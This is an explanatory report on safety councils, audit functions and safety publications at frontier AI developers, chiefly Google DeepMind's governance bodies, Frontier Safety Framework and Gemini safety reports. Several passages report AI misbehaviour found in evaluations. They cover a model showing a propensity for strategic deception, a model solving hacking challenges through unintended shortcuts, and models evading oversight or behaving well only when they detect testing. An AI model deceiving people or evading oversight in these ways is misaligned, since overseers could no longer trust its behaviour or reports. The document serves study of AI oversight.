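# Internal safety bodies and public safety reports at frontier AI companies

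## What safety bodies and safety reports are, and how to test their independence

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the best known. Their models could help a malicious user make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) could do damage that nobody asked for. The developer is the first to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Developers have set up councils, board committees and trusts to review these decisions, and they publish reports on what they tested and found.

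The developer also earns money from the release. The reviewers often draw a salary from the company whose product they review, and they rely on what the company shows them. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), an outsider can raise or publish a concern at most of these companies but cannot halt anything. Halting a release therefore depends largely on the internal bodies and how independent they are of the people who want to ship.

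### Kinds of body

A safety body's independence is easier to judge from who picks its members, what they can see and what they can stop than from its name. A "committee" may be a group of directors with power over the chief executive, or a group of staff who meet on top of their main jobs.

| Body | Who appoints and removes members | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management council | Executives, who can also disband it | Most internal material, through daily work | Whatever the chief executive lets them stop |
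| Board committee | The board, from among its directors | Mainly what management sends up | A launch, if the board has given them that power or backs them |
| Outside trust | Depends on its founding documents; the company often picks the first trustees | What the company has agreed to share | Usually nothing directly; it acts through a contract or through the directors it elects |
| Advisory group | The company | What the company chooses to show | Nothing |
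| Internal audit | The board hires and fires its head | In principle, everything the work requires | Nothing; it takes its findings to the board |

Management councils have the best information but the least protection. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) points out that members who are employees know whom to ask and how the company really works. But they have no legal means of enforcing a decision, and little protection if they argue for something unpopular. Such a council can still catch many mistakes that the chief executive would want caught, but it is weakest when safety conflicts with revenue.

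A committee of directors, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, can draw on the board's power to replace senior executives. But most outside directors work part-time and learn about the company from the executives they oversee. Schuett (2024) warns in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that these executives may tell the board what they think it wants to hear.

An outside trust can gain influence over a company by contract or by choosing some of its directors. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what users may post on Facebook and Instagram, works by contract. Meta funds a trust, which funds a separate company that hires the board's members. In 2023 the Oversight Board was the only ethics board Schuett, Reuel and Carlier knew of that could make binding decisions, and those covered content moderation, not AI models. A company that ignores such a decision faces,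 at worst, liability for breach of contract. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes some of the company's directors, who then have whatever powers directors have.

Members of an advisory group can always resign, and sometimes they have no other power. In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board. Nine of the eleven members resigned, which effectively ended the board. In 2019 Google shut down its external advisory council on AI after a week, amid protests over the choice of members.

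### Kinds of publication

The safety framework is the only document these companies publish that is mainly about the future. In it, a company names the dangerous capabilities it tests for, sets a level for each (a capability threshold), and states what it will do if a model reaches that level. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy. Ideally, the promise is conditional and measurable. If tests show a specified level of ability, safeguards must meet a specified standard, and if they don't, the company pauses development or deployment.

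Few frameworks come close to that. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, read twelve of them and found that most hedge important steps, including pausing, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". It is often unclear who has the final say. Such vague wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has broken its commitments. California can still fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is not yet clear exactly what counts as a violation.

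A system card, or model card, comes out with a single model and describes its testing, risks and safeguards. It covers work already done and contains few commitments about the next model. Outsiders can repeat some of the tests once they have the model, but they need the company's cooperation for tests run internally. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether its open model gpt-oss-120b could be retrained to reach dangerous levels of ability. METR worked from documents and did not test the model. A review of this kind can show whether a method is sound, but not whether the staff carried it out properly.

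Risk reports go further because the company has to argue from its evidence how much danger its models pose and why it considers that danger acceptable. Outsiders can then challenge each premise of the argument. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR did roughly this with Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by its own models. Anthropic supplied written answers, interviews and responses to a checklist of assumptions, and METR rated where the evidence was strong and where it was weak. But METR relied mostly on Anthropic's answers rather than on the underlying sensitive material. The public sees even less. The bibliography of *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists a redacted version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

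The annual responsibility report is the loosest of the four. It covers a company's AI policies, reviews and safety work over a year, not just one model, so it is useful for learning which bodies exist and what they are supposed to do. But a statement that a council reviewed many projects gives readers nothing to test unless the company also discloses how many the council changed or refused.

### The Three Lines Model

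A director who has read all four documents still does not know whether the tests behind them worked. Other industries use the Three Lines Model as a standard way to find out. It comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional association, and the current version, from July 2026, is one of the IIA's *Statements of Position*.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in June. The product team is the first line and owns the risk, which means it tests whether the model will help someone make a pathogen, builds the filters that block such requests, and is accountable for both. A risk team is the second line. It notices that every test prompt was in English, asks for a rerun in other languages, and objects to the June date. The chief executive hears both teams, orders the rerun, and keeps the date.

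Internal audit, the third line, has no part in that decision. Its staff check whether the procedure worked, including whether the tests measured what the product team thought they measured, whether the risk team's objection reached the chief executive in full, and whether the filter now running is the one the testers approved. If they discover that the rerun never happened, the head of internal audit reports this to the directors in a session without executives. The directors can then order a fix or, in the extreme case, replace the chief executive.

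The risk team could not have done the audit in the example. It may report directly to the board, but its advice feeds into management's decisions. For that reason the IIA, in the version of the model before the 2026 one, called second-line roles "never fully independent from management". As Schuett describes it, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risk is, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that report. Auditors also must not give assurance on work they recently did themselves, so if the head of audit in the example had helped write the launch procedure, somebody else would have to audit it.

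The lines are roles, not departments, and the boundary between the first two can blur. The 2026 revision keeps the basic structure, but *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, in the trade publication GRC Report, criticizes it for dropping the clear examples of second-line functions. The boundary is especially hard to draw at AI companies. A safety team that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and then measures how well it refuses is doing both first-line and second-line work.

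### The case for internal audit at AI developers

Schuett argues that everyone involved in a safety framework has a strong reason to conclude that the safeguards are adequate, because the framework promises a pause if they fall short, and a pause would be extremely expensive. These people may follow only the letter of the framework. An auditor who sits in on meetings, interviews staff and reads the files might notice this. The auditor might also notice that the company has not tested for the capability that matters, that the people who built the model are grading it, or that the model behaves well only because it can tell it is being tested.

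An internal audit unit would also help the board. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information from them. Altman returned, and directors who had voted to dismiss him had to leave. Schuett grants that it is hard to tell what an internal audit unit would have changed. It would at least have given the directors a source of information independent of the chief executive. Employees could also have taken concerns to it if, for example, an engineer had found a serious flaw and their boss wanted to release anyway.

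Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Those findings are correlations, and they largely concern money rather than tests for dangerous capabilities. Schuett had no case in AI to study, because he could find no frontier developer with an internal audit unit, based on public information. At the end of 2025, Stelling and colleagues still gave seven of the twelve frameworks they read no credit for involving internal audit.

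Schuett admits three limits to internal audit. First, it can slow a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, and an auditor who found flaws in that work might have added weeks or months, though Schuett thinks such a delay would serve society and perhaps the company too. Second, management can capture the auditors informally, even if they are independent on paper. Third, the benefits depend on able people, and few of them know both auditing and AI. Capture is the most awkward limit because the unit is meant to be independent of management. By proposing outside auditors and, eventually, regulation as the remedy, Schuett in effect concedes that internal audit cannot guarantee its own independence.

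Gomez and colleagues take up the practical side, in four choices.

Auditors can examine the model, the systems around it, or the company's governance. Checks on the model give the most direct view of dangerous abilities, but they go out of date fastest because users find new ways around the safeguards. Checks on surrounding systems, such as who can copy the model and whether monitoring raises an alarm, stay valid longer. Governance checks are the cheapest and stay valid longest, but they may not reflect what the company actually does. In 2017, the credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and incident policies, but it left a known software flaw unpatched and intruders exploited it.

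Employees can do the work without secret material leaving the company, but they appear to be assessing themselves. An outside firm looks more independent, but the company has to send it sensitive files. The paper leans towards a mixture, with a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in specialists.

The professional norm is to audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major model release about every 110 days, so an annual audit could be three models behind. They suggest keeping yearly audits for governance, adding quick six-to-eight-week reviews after a shock, and automating some of the monitoring.

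The value of the other three choices depends on the last one, access. An auditor who sees only policies and organisation charts can confirm that a rule exists, but needs interviews and incident records to find out whether anyone follows it. Checking the model takes logs and test results, and sometimes the model's own internal files, which are also what a thief would most want. The paper proposes supervised rooms and time-limited access, and says that if a company still refuses, the auditors should state openly that they can offer only limited assurance.

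Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must assign responsibility for assessing how they manage the most serious risks, and must have the results reported to the board. The code does not specify who should do the assessment.

### Five questions for any safety body

1. Who appoints and removes its members? Schuett, Reuel and Carlier would let a body choose its own later members, and would bar the company from removing anyone over the substance of a decision. Money belongs under the same question. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension.

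2. What information reaches it? A company can withhold a finding, send it late or bury it in a long document, without anyone meaning to deceive. A body that can demand files and talk to staff in private is much harder to mislead than one that waits for a briefing.

3. Can it stop a launch or a contract? These are separate powers. A council that reviews new models may have no say when the sales side offers an existing one to an army. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a stop power that nobody has used or tested as a mere claim, and banking gives them their warning: Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and worried about the bank for years, but never used the strongest of them before it collapsed in 2023. They do not want a simple count of stops, however. The number of decisions that changed after someone objected is more telling.

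4. What must it publish? "Must" matters here, since a company that may publish can also stay silent in a bad year. For Rosenbacke and colleagues a checkable answer has a named person who made the decision, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and either a tested power to stop or a plain admission that there is none.

5. Who checks it? *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out a long-term plan for outside auditors to examine a company's safety practices as a whole, with continuous monitoring in place of a single report. It also calls for safeguards on the auditors' own independence. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars; Andersen signed the accounts, and neither firm survived.

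## Google DeepMind's safety councils and launch reviews

Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Google's Gemini models, got its first safety body in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. DeepMind's founders tried twice to prevent Google from having full control of their technology, and Google once invited outsiders to advise it. None of these attempts produced lasting independent oversight. The bodies that review Gemini today consist of Google staff and executives and, in one case, directors of its parent company, Alphabet.

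### The ethics board, the attempt at separation and ATEAC

Google bought DeepMind, then a small London company, in January 2014. *DeepMind and Google*, an article in The Economist's magazine 1843, gives the price as $600 million. *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* (Lin and Selinger, 2014) noted that DeepMind had insisted on an ethics board.

On paper, the arrangement favoured DeepMind's founders. Futurism, summarising the 1843 article, reports that co-founder Demis Hassabis and the original team controlled the board, not Google. But DeepMind would not reveal who sat on the board, what it discussed or even whether it had officially met. The Guardian asked several times and got one answer on the record, in January 2016, when Hassabis said that the board had convened, that it was progressing very well and that it was internal.

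A secret board can restrain a company if its members have real powers and use them, but nobody outside Google would have noticed if the company had ignored this one. DeepMind's founders also seem to have thought the board was not enough, since they spent years asking for something stronger.

DeepMind's founders wanted a separate legal structure for the company, with a semi-independent board, because they thought no single corporation should control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. One option was a legal form used by nonprofits. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, refused, and the talks ended in 2021. The founders had little leverage beyond threatening to leave, because Google already owned the company and paid for its researchers and computers.

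In March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), whose eight outside members were to meet four times that year and advise on problems such as facial recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements on transgender rights and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

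Google had chosen the members alone, so it could not cite an agreed procedure when staff objected. The council also had no powers, so Google gave up very little by closing it. A body that could block a launch would have been harder to close after a week of objections, though Google would also have been less willing to create one. No one knows how useful the council's advice would have been.

### The four present bodies

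Google has since built its oversight from the inside. By its own descriptions, only one of the four main bodies now approves anything.

| Body | Who sits on it | What it looks at | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | An internal group; Lila Ibrahim (chief operating officer) and Helen King (vice president for responsibility) co-chair it | Research, projects and collaborations | Advises |
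| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist, leads it | Extreme risks from future AGI | Recommends |
| Launch Review forum | Google's description gives no names | Releases of Gemini models | Approves |
| AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and Alphabet directors | Long-term opportunities and risks of AGI | Recommends |

The Responsibility and Safety Council is the broadest of the four. It checks DeepMind's work against Google's AI Principles, the company's published statement of what it wants its AI to do and avoid, and can review partnerships as well as models. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* web page describes the council's role as "advising and partnering with" research and product teams, which does not sound like veto power. Ibrahim, as chief operating officer, also helps run the organisation whose projects the council judges, which is the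 usual weakness of a management council.

Legg's council works closely with it on dangers that today's models may not yet pose. In an April 2025 post, Google DeepMind (2025) described the council's job as analysing AGI risk and best practices and recommending safety measures. Both councils previously had a firmer role under the February 2025 version of Google's safety framework, when they were among the bodies that could approve the company's response to a model coming close to a dangerous level of ability.

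The Launch Review forum makes the most commercially important decision. It "approves model releases", according to Google's annual responsibility report, the *Progress Report* (2026). Products that use Gemini go through a different process, which combines launch software, central risk reviews by experts and several forums for applications. So the people who clear a model may not be the people who clear its use in a browser or an email program. In describing the forum, Google does not say who chairs it, whether a safety specialist can block a majority, or how often it has turned a model down.

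The AGI Futures Council includes both senior managers and directors of Alphabet, and is the only one of the four with such a link to the board. It deals with long-term matters, including international standards and "scientific moonshots", and only makes recommendations. It is not a substitute for internal audit because managers sit on it.

In February 2026, Google described the forum and the Futures Council in a passage on its governance forums that did not mention the two older councils. DeepMind's website still listed the older councils in March. DeepMind changed its leadership in August, and it is unclear whether all four bodies continued unchanged.

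### The Frontier Safety Framework, step by step

These bodies are supposed to apply Google DeepMind's current safety framework, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (April 2026). It takes a model through four stages: a capability threshold, an early warning, a response plan and a sign-off.

Google's main thresholds, its Critical Capability Levels, mark the points at which a model without safeguards could raise the risk of severe harm. To set one, Google maps the main ways a model could cause a disaster, then looks for the smallest set of abilities the model would need. Google has set levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. It has also set two for AI research, because a model that speeds up research could leave society less able to manage what comes next. The higher one applies when a model can do all the work of any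 Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

Version 3.1 added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". One level covers weapons, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the latter when it understands its own circumstances and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model seriously undermining human control.

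Google has made some of these thresholds harder to check. Version 2.0 of the framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example of the lower research threshold, and set the threshold for help with major cyberattacks at a cost reduction of at least tenfold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), published seven months later, contains neither number. Progress must now accelerate "substantially" from historical rates to meet the research threshold, and a model's help must add expected harm "at severe scale" to meet the cyberattack threshold. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported that AI research had not accelerated significantly from end to end, but readers can no longer check this finding against a number in the framework.

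The second stage, early warning, exists because a model can improve between full assessments. Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level and runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close the model is to that level. Testers try to give the model suitable tools and computing power, so that they measure what people could do with it after release. For instance, Gemini 3.1 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but did not reach the critical level, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies.

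A new frontier model needs a full assessment before Google first releases it outside the company. Later versions need one only if Google believes they have gained meaningful abilities that could undermine its earlier argument that the risk was acceptable. Google can also skip the assessment for a small release to trusted testers, if the reviewers accept the remaining risk.

When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google analyses the danger, with outside experts "as needed", and draws up a response plan. Most plans use two kinds of safeguard. Security measures stop people from stealing or altering the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Deployment measures make the model harder to misuse, for example by training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use and closing accounts. If Google decides that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the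 critical level, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. This can be reasonable, since people soon ignore alerts that come too early, but it also means that a company under pressure to release a model can change its own threshold.

Version 2.0 of the framework allowed the response plan to put deployment or further development on hold if the available safeguards might not be enough, until better ones were ready. Google removed that provision in version 3.0 and has not restored it. Google can still hold back a release, because releases require approval, but the framework no longer mentions pausing development.

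For the sign-off, staff assess the residual risk, which is the danger that remains with safeguards in place. If the model has reached a critical level, they add a safety case, a reviewable argument that the risk is now acceptable. The model can't be released until "the appropriate governance function" agrees. For models with dangerous research or stealth abilities, the same rule covers high-risk uses inside Google, such as automating AI research. The framework is stricter here than version 2.0, which required such a review only before general release.

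Google does not identify this governance function. Version 2.0 named the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as examples of bodies that could approve a response plan. The Launch Review forum is now the most likely candidate because it approves model releases, but this is an inference. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a staff member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the new lower tier and the tighter security. It criticises the governance section, a single short paragraph, for leaving out who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a deployment and what happens when teams disagree.

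The reviewers also have wide discretion over what is acceptable. They may consider that another company's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, in which case Google's release adds less danger. This makes sense for a single release, but if every developer argues this way, the least careful one sets the standard. Outside organisations test the models, and the Argon report has sections on their work for each type of misuse, but the framework does not give them a vote.

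### The change of leadership in August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day. He and Pichai announced in their memos to staff, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, that he would become chair of the laboratory and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai, and the post of DeepMind chief executive ceased to exist. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left at the same time to start a company.

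Neither memo mentions safety review. Pichai wrote that Google had to "accelerate all this work", and its delays explain why. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines. Three engineers blamed Google's failure to prioritize coding, so the delays are little evidence of whether safety reviewers were holding anything up.

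The engineers also told Nolan that the lab was losing some independence. One called the change a small step in a gradual trend. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* describes the same worry among staff, some of whom noticed that Hassabis had been a chief executive while Kavukcuoglu was only a senior vice president. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was moving to California and told Nolan that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Research autonomy does not necessarily include authority over releases, and neither article covers the councils or the Launch Review forum.

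The formal structure may not have changed much, since Pichai ran Google before August and still does. But Kavukcuoglu now runs Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app, and reports directly to Pichai, who wants everything to go faster. If the Launch Review forum reports to the head of DeepMind, it reports to the executive who gains most from launching on time. That was largely true under Hassabis too, but he had a Nobel Prize, a founder's authority and a long record of arguing with Google about control. He can still advise, but his post carries no day-to-day responsibility.

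The first launches since then do not suggest that Google has abandoned caution. On 30 September, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (AFP, 2026) reported that Google was withholding Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model at the time, from the public for now. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) explained that a select group of cybersecurity defenders would get it first. This was a real commercial sacrifice for a company that was behind its rivals. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced the next model on 28 October as Google's strongest, with leading cybersecurity skills, and *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers 13 days later. Better safeguards, or a smaller risk than Google had expected, might justify the shorter wait.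 It is not publicly known whether the forum demanded the restrictions on Argon or merely approved a plan that management already had.

### Trust or formal structures

After failing to win a separate legal structure, Hassabis changed his mind about how to keep AI safe inside a company. He now thinks that a governance board would probably not do the right thing in a crisis, and that it is better to build trust with the people in charge and be involved when they make decisions.

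This argument has some merit. OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive in 2023, but he was soon reinstated. Google dissolved ATEAC after a dispute over its membership. Somebody who works with the decision-makers every day hears about a plan early, when it is still easy to change, and can influence it without a public fight. Many of the best interventions of this kind would leave no trace, so it is unfair to judge the approach only by the decisions that became controversial.

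But it also makes the approach almost impossible to check. A person with a say in decisions faces the same pressure as a board, and also has shares, friendships and a career at stake. In April 2026 Google signed a contract that allows the Pentagon to use Gemini for any lawful purpose, although Hassabis had signed a pledge against autonomous weapons in 2018. Perhaps the terms would have been worse without him, but nobody outside can know. The approach also depends on one person. Hassabis gave up a large part of his role in August, and whatever understanding he had with Pichai does not pass automatically to Kavukcuoglu.

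Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, drafted a plan for an advisory body to review sensitive contracts. Nolan reports that he later resigned, in June, over the Pentagon contract. Under the plan, Google would have had to disclose each decision to overrule the body in a yearly report to its AI staff. It could have abolished the body only after giving notice and disclosing any unresolved violations. This partly answers Hassabis's objection, because the plan does not assume that the reviewers will win. The 2014 board was easy to ignore quietly, and the plan would have made that harder. One weakness was that the chief scientist would have appointed the members. Jeff Dean, who held that post, did not take up the idea and left Google in August.

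## Google's annual responsibility report

Google has published a yearly report on its responsible AI work since 2019, and Microsoft now publishes one too. Google's reports of February 2025 and February 2026 are 17 and 16 pages long. They describe Google's rules, teams and tests, but very few of the decisions that followed. Google's reports on individual models contain much more evidence, but also leave out who made those decisions.

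### How Google organises the two reports

Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) has four main parts, named after the functions in a risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). "Govern" covers policies and launch reviews, "map" covers the search for risks, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers safeguards such as filters and staged releases. Because the framework is public, readers can compare Google's account with that of any other company that uses it.

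Google dropped this layout a year later. In the 2026 report, Google lists seven layers of governance on one page: research, policies and frameworks, testing, mitigation, launch review and reporting, monitoring and enforcement, and governance forums. Most of the rest consists of case studies, and four pages are about benefits such as flood warnings, eye screening and genetics. Richardson and King (2026), in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, the post announcing the report, argue that responsibility also means giving people broad access to useful tools. They may be right, but the pages on benefits don't help readers judge whether Gemini was safe to release.

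In its 2025 report, Google wrote only that "executive reviewers" with expertise in responsible AI made launch decisions, but in the 2026 report it named the Launch Review forum.

### The figures

The only safety figure in both reports is the number of exercises by Google's content red team, which attacks the company's products to find out what harmful material they will produce.

| Item | February 2025 | February 2026 |
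|---|---|---|
| Content red-team exercises | Over 150, no period given | Over 350 in 2025 |
| Papers on responsible AI | Over 300, no period given | No total |
| Money for AI education and training | $120 million | No figure |
| Security professionals who took Google's AI risk self-assessment | 19,000 | No figure |
| Outside rating of Google Cloud's AI governance | "Mature" | Not mentioned |
| Named outside testers of the main Gemini model | None | Apollo Research, Vaultis, Dreadnode and the UK AI Security Institute |

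The 150 exercises may cover one year or several. Either way, the team probably did about twice as much in 2025 as in any earlier year, if Google counts exercises consistently. But this measures effort, and Google does not disclose how many serious flaws the exercises uncovered, how many it fixed before launch, or whether any delayed a release.

The other figures are even less useful for tracking safety. Spending on education does not measure anything about the models, and the self-assessment is a questionnaire for people outside Google. Even the figures for benefits are hard to use. The 2026 foreword mentions flood forecasts for 700 million people, while a later page refers to coverage of floods affecting over 2 billion. These may be different measures, but Google does not explain the gap.

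### What both reports leave out

A reader of the two reports cannot learn about:

- Launches that Google delayed or refused. Google describes staged releases, such as that of its research assistant NotebookLM, which went to 50 trusted testers and then to a US waiting list. It names no launch that reviewers stopped or postponed.
- Disagreements. There is no case in which a safety team objected and managers overruled it, or the reverse.
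- Council minutes. The closest thing is a passage from 2025 about AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of molecules. A council of senior internal experts reviewed its safety assessment and gave "further feedback", but Google does not disclose the feedback or what it changed.
- Military contracts. Neither report mentions one. The 2025 report does mention updated AI Principles, but not that Google had removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons.
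- Failed tests. For its open Gemma models, Google wrote in 2025 that the results were "within acceptable thresholds", and gave neither the results nor the thresholds.

Google has reasons to keep some of this private. Reviewers might stop objecting in writing if they expected Google to publish the minutes, and details of a cancelled product could help a competitor. Neither reason applies to publishing how many launches reviewers approved, changed, delayed and refused each year.

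### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In the February 2025 report, Google also wrote that it published model cards and technical reports "regularly". In late March it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without either. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics thought this broke promises Google had made at the White House in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google had promised at the White House to publish a report, including safety tests, for each significant new model. It first replied that its report was forthcoming.

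Google published a six-page card on 16 April. A spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion that Google had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a more detailed technical report would follow once the final version of the model family was fully available. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called the card's safety information "meager".

Google could reasonably argue that its promise to publish a report did not necessarily mean publishing it on launch day. But people had been using the model for about three weeks without seeing any safety results. If the full report is due only when a preview ends, the company can also delay it by extending the preview.

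In the first version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google also promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". By 9 May it had removed that promise from the card's opening note. The AI Agent Index, a university catalogue of AI agents, notes that Google gave no absolute figures for its tests of whether the model followed usage policies. Readers could see whether the model had improved on its predecessor, but not how often it still violated them.

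Google does not mention the dispute in its 2026 annual report, which covers the year in which it happened.

### One risk in the Gemini 3 Pro report

Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, publishing a 25-page safety report with the launch in November 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that it contains more essential information than earlier cards. Public criticism may have helped, though new rules in Europe and California were also pushing companies towards disclosure.

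Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers several severe risks. The model crossed an alert threshold only for cyberattacks, which makes them the most informative risk to follow.

Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years to work out how much help a model would have to give attackers to reach the critical level. Specialists estimated what each phase had cost the attackers, from scouting the target to doing the damage, and Google estimated how much of the phase AI could automate. The report does not include these estimates, so outsiders cannot check how much help would reach that level.

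The main test was a set of hacking challenges that Google developed with an outside organisation. Google concentrated on the 12 hardest, each testing one difficult step, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. The model could run programs and search the web. It had 75 attempts at each challenge, and a single success counted as solving it.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 challenges, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved two of them through shortcuts the designers had not intended, but specialists counted both because they thought it could probably have solved them properly. Google also gave it better tools and more steps than earlier models, which may explain part of the improvement.

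This result put the model above the alert threshold, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had already crossed. Google had expected the first set of challenges to become too easy and had commissioned 13 harder ones, each simulating a whole multi-stage attack. Gemini 3 Pro could not complete any of them from start to finish. Google's specialists concluded that the model was still below the critical level. Outside testers, whom the report does not name, found that it was fast at some well-defined tasks but had more trouble with hard ones.

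Google kept its safeguards against cyber misuse in place and judged the model "acceptable for deployment". It wrote that the launch decision was "reviewed and approved through Google's internal decision making processes". The report gives no name, committee, vote or date for that approval.

Zero out of 13 is a clear result that a reader can at least argue with, and it supports the claim that the model could not carry out a complex attack alone. It is weaker evidence about a skilled attacker who uses the model for the stages it does well and handles the rest. Google does not disclose how far the model got in each attack, or how many complete attacks would have put it at the critical level. Google DeepMind promises "the full results" in its safety reports on its website, but the results on the harder challenges were preliminary, and Google said it hoped to give more details later. Samadi (2026),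 in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compared several companies' documents, including those for Gemini 3 Pro, and found that readers get a summary of the company's judgement and can only partly trace it back to the decision record.

The report also contains findings that Google could easily have left out. Google at first could not rule out that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the critical level for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Further analysis put it below that level, but it had crossed the alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro did not cross the threshold, although it did better on some biology tests. By then, Google had changed its method to focus on expected real-world harm instead of capability alone. The new method may well be better, but readers cannot tell how much of the difference in results came from the model and how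 much from the method.

In another set of tests, outside evaluators found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at avoiding detection.

Three months later, in the annual report, Google called Gemini 3 its "most secure model yet". It linked to the safety report but did not mention the cyber alert or the deception finding. It did name some of the outside testers, whom the longer report had left anonymous.

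### The Gemini 4 documents

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than three times as long. New sections cover how well the safeguards work, including whether they catch the right requests and how well they resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's rules. Another new section covers trusted access, the arrangement that gave cybersecurity defenders Argon first.

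Google also assessed AI research more broadly for Argon than for Gemini 3 Pro, where it relied largely on five engineering tasks from a public benchmark. It found that AI was automating some components of AI research, though people remained involved. It assessed whether Argon cheats or oversteps its instructions, and set out the key assumptions behind its view of the risk of losing control. Those assumptions are especially useful to outsiders because a conclusion about risk can be wrong even when every test result is correct.

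Google has also dropped its separate level for models that can defeat monitoring. The Gemini 3 Pro report used two exploratory levels for models that might undermine human control, and the higher one was for a model that could do so even while people monitored its outputs. The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a single tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. The new loss-of-control assessment may cover the same risk.

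Timing remains a weak point. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's safety work on 13 October, 13 days after Google announced the model's limited release. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, went first to selected cybersecurity defenders on 28 October while Google worked on its safeguards. A version of the index on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page last updated on 5 November had no entry for Carbon. Google opened the model to the public five days later and may have added a card then.

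### Publicity or a record

There is a strong case that the annual reports are publicity. The executives responsible for the work write the forewords, and the 2026 report includes a scientist's praise for one of Google's models. Google chooses the examples and figures, and no outside auditor vouches for the contents, so a company could publish much the same report after a bad year.

Google's annual reports are still useful because they also cover child safety, privacy and everyday products, while the safety reports on single models concentrate on severe risks. Some of what Google writes about those products is easy to test. For example, it stated in 2026 that its agent in the Chrome browser needs a person's confirmation before it makes a payment or posts on social media, which anyone with access to the agent can check.

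A dated statement also makes it harder for a company to change its account later. *Responsible AI*, Google's post announcing the 2025 report, placed it in a series going back to 2019. Anyone can compare the 2025 report's statement about regular model cards with what happened in March. Google has also publicly named the Launch Review forum as the body that approves models, so it would have to explain a major release that bypassed the forum.

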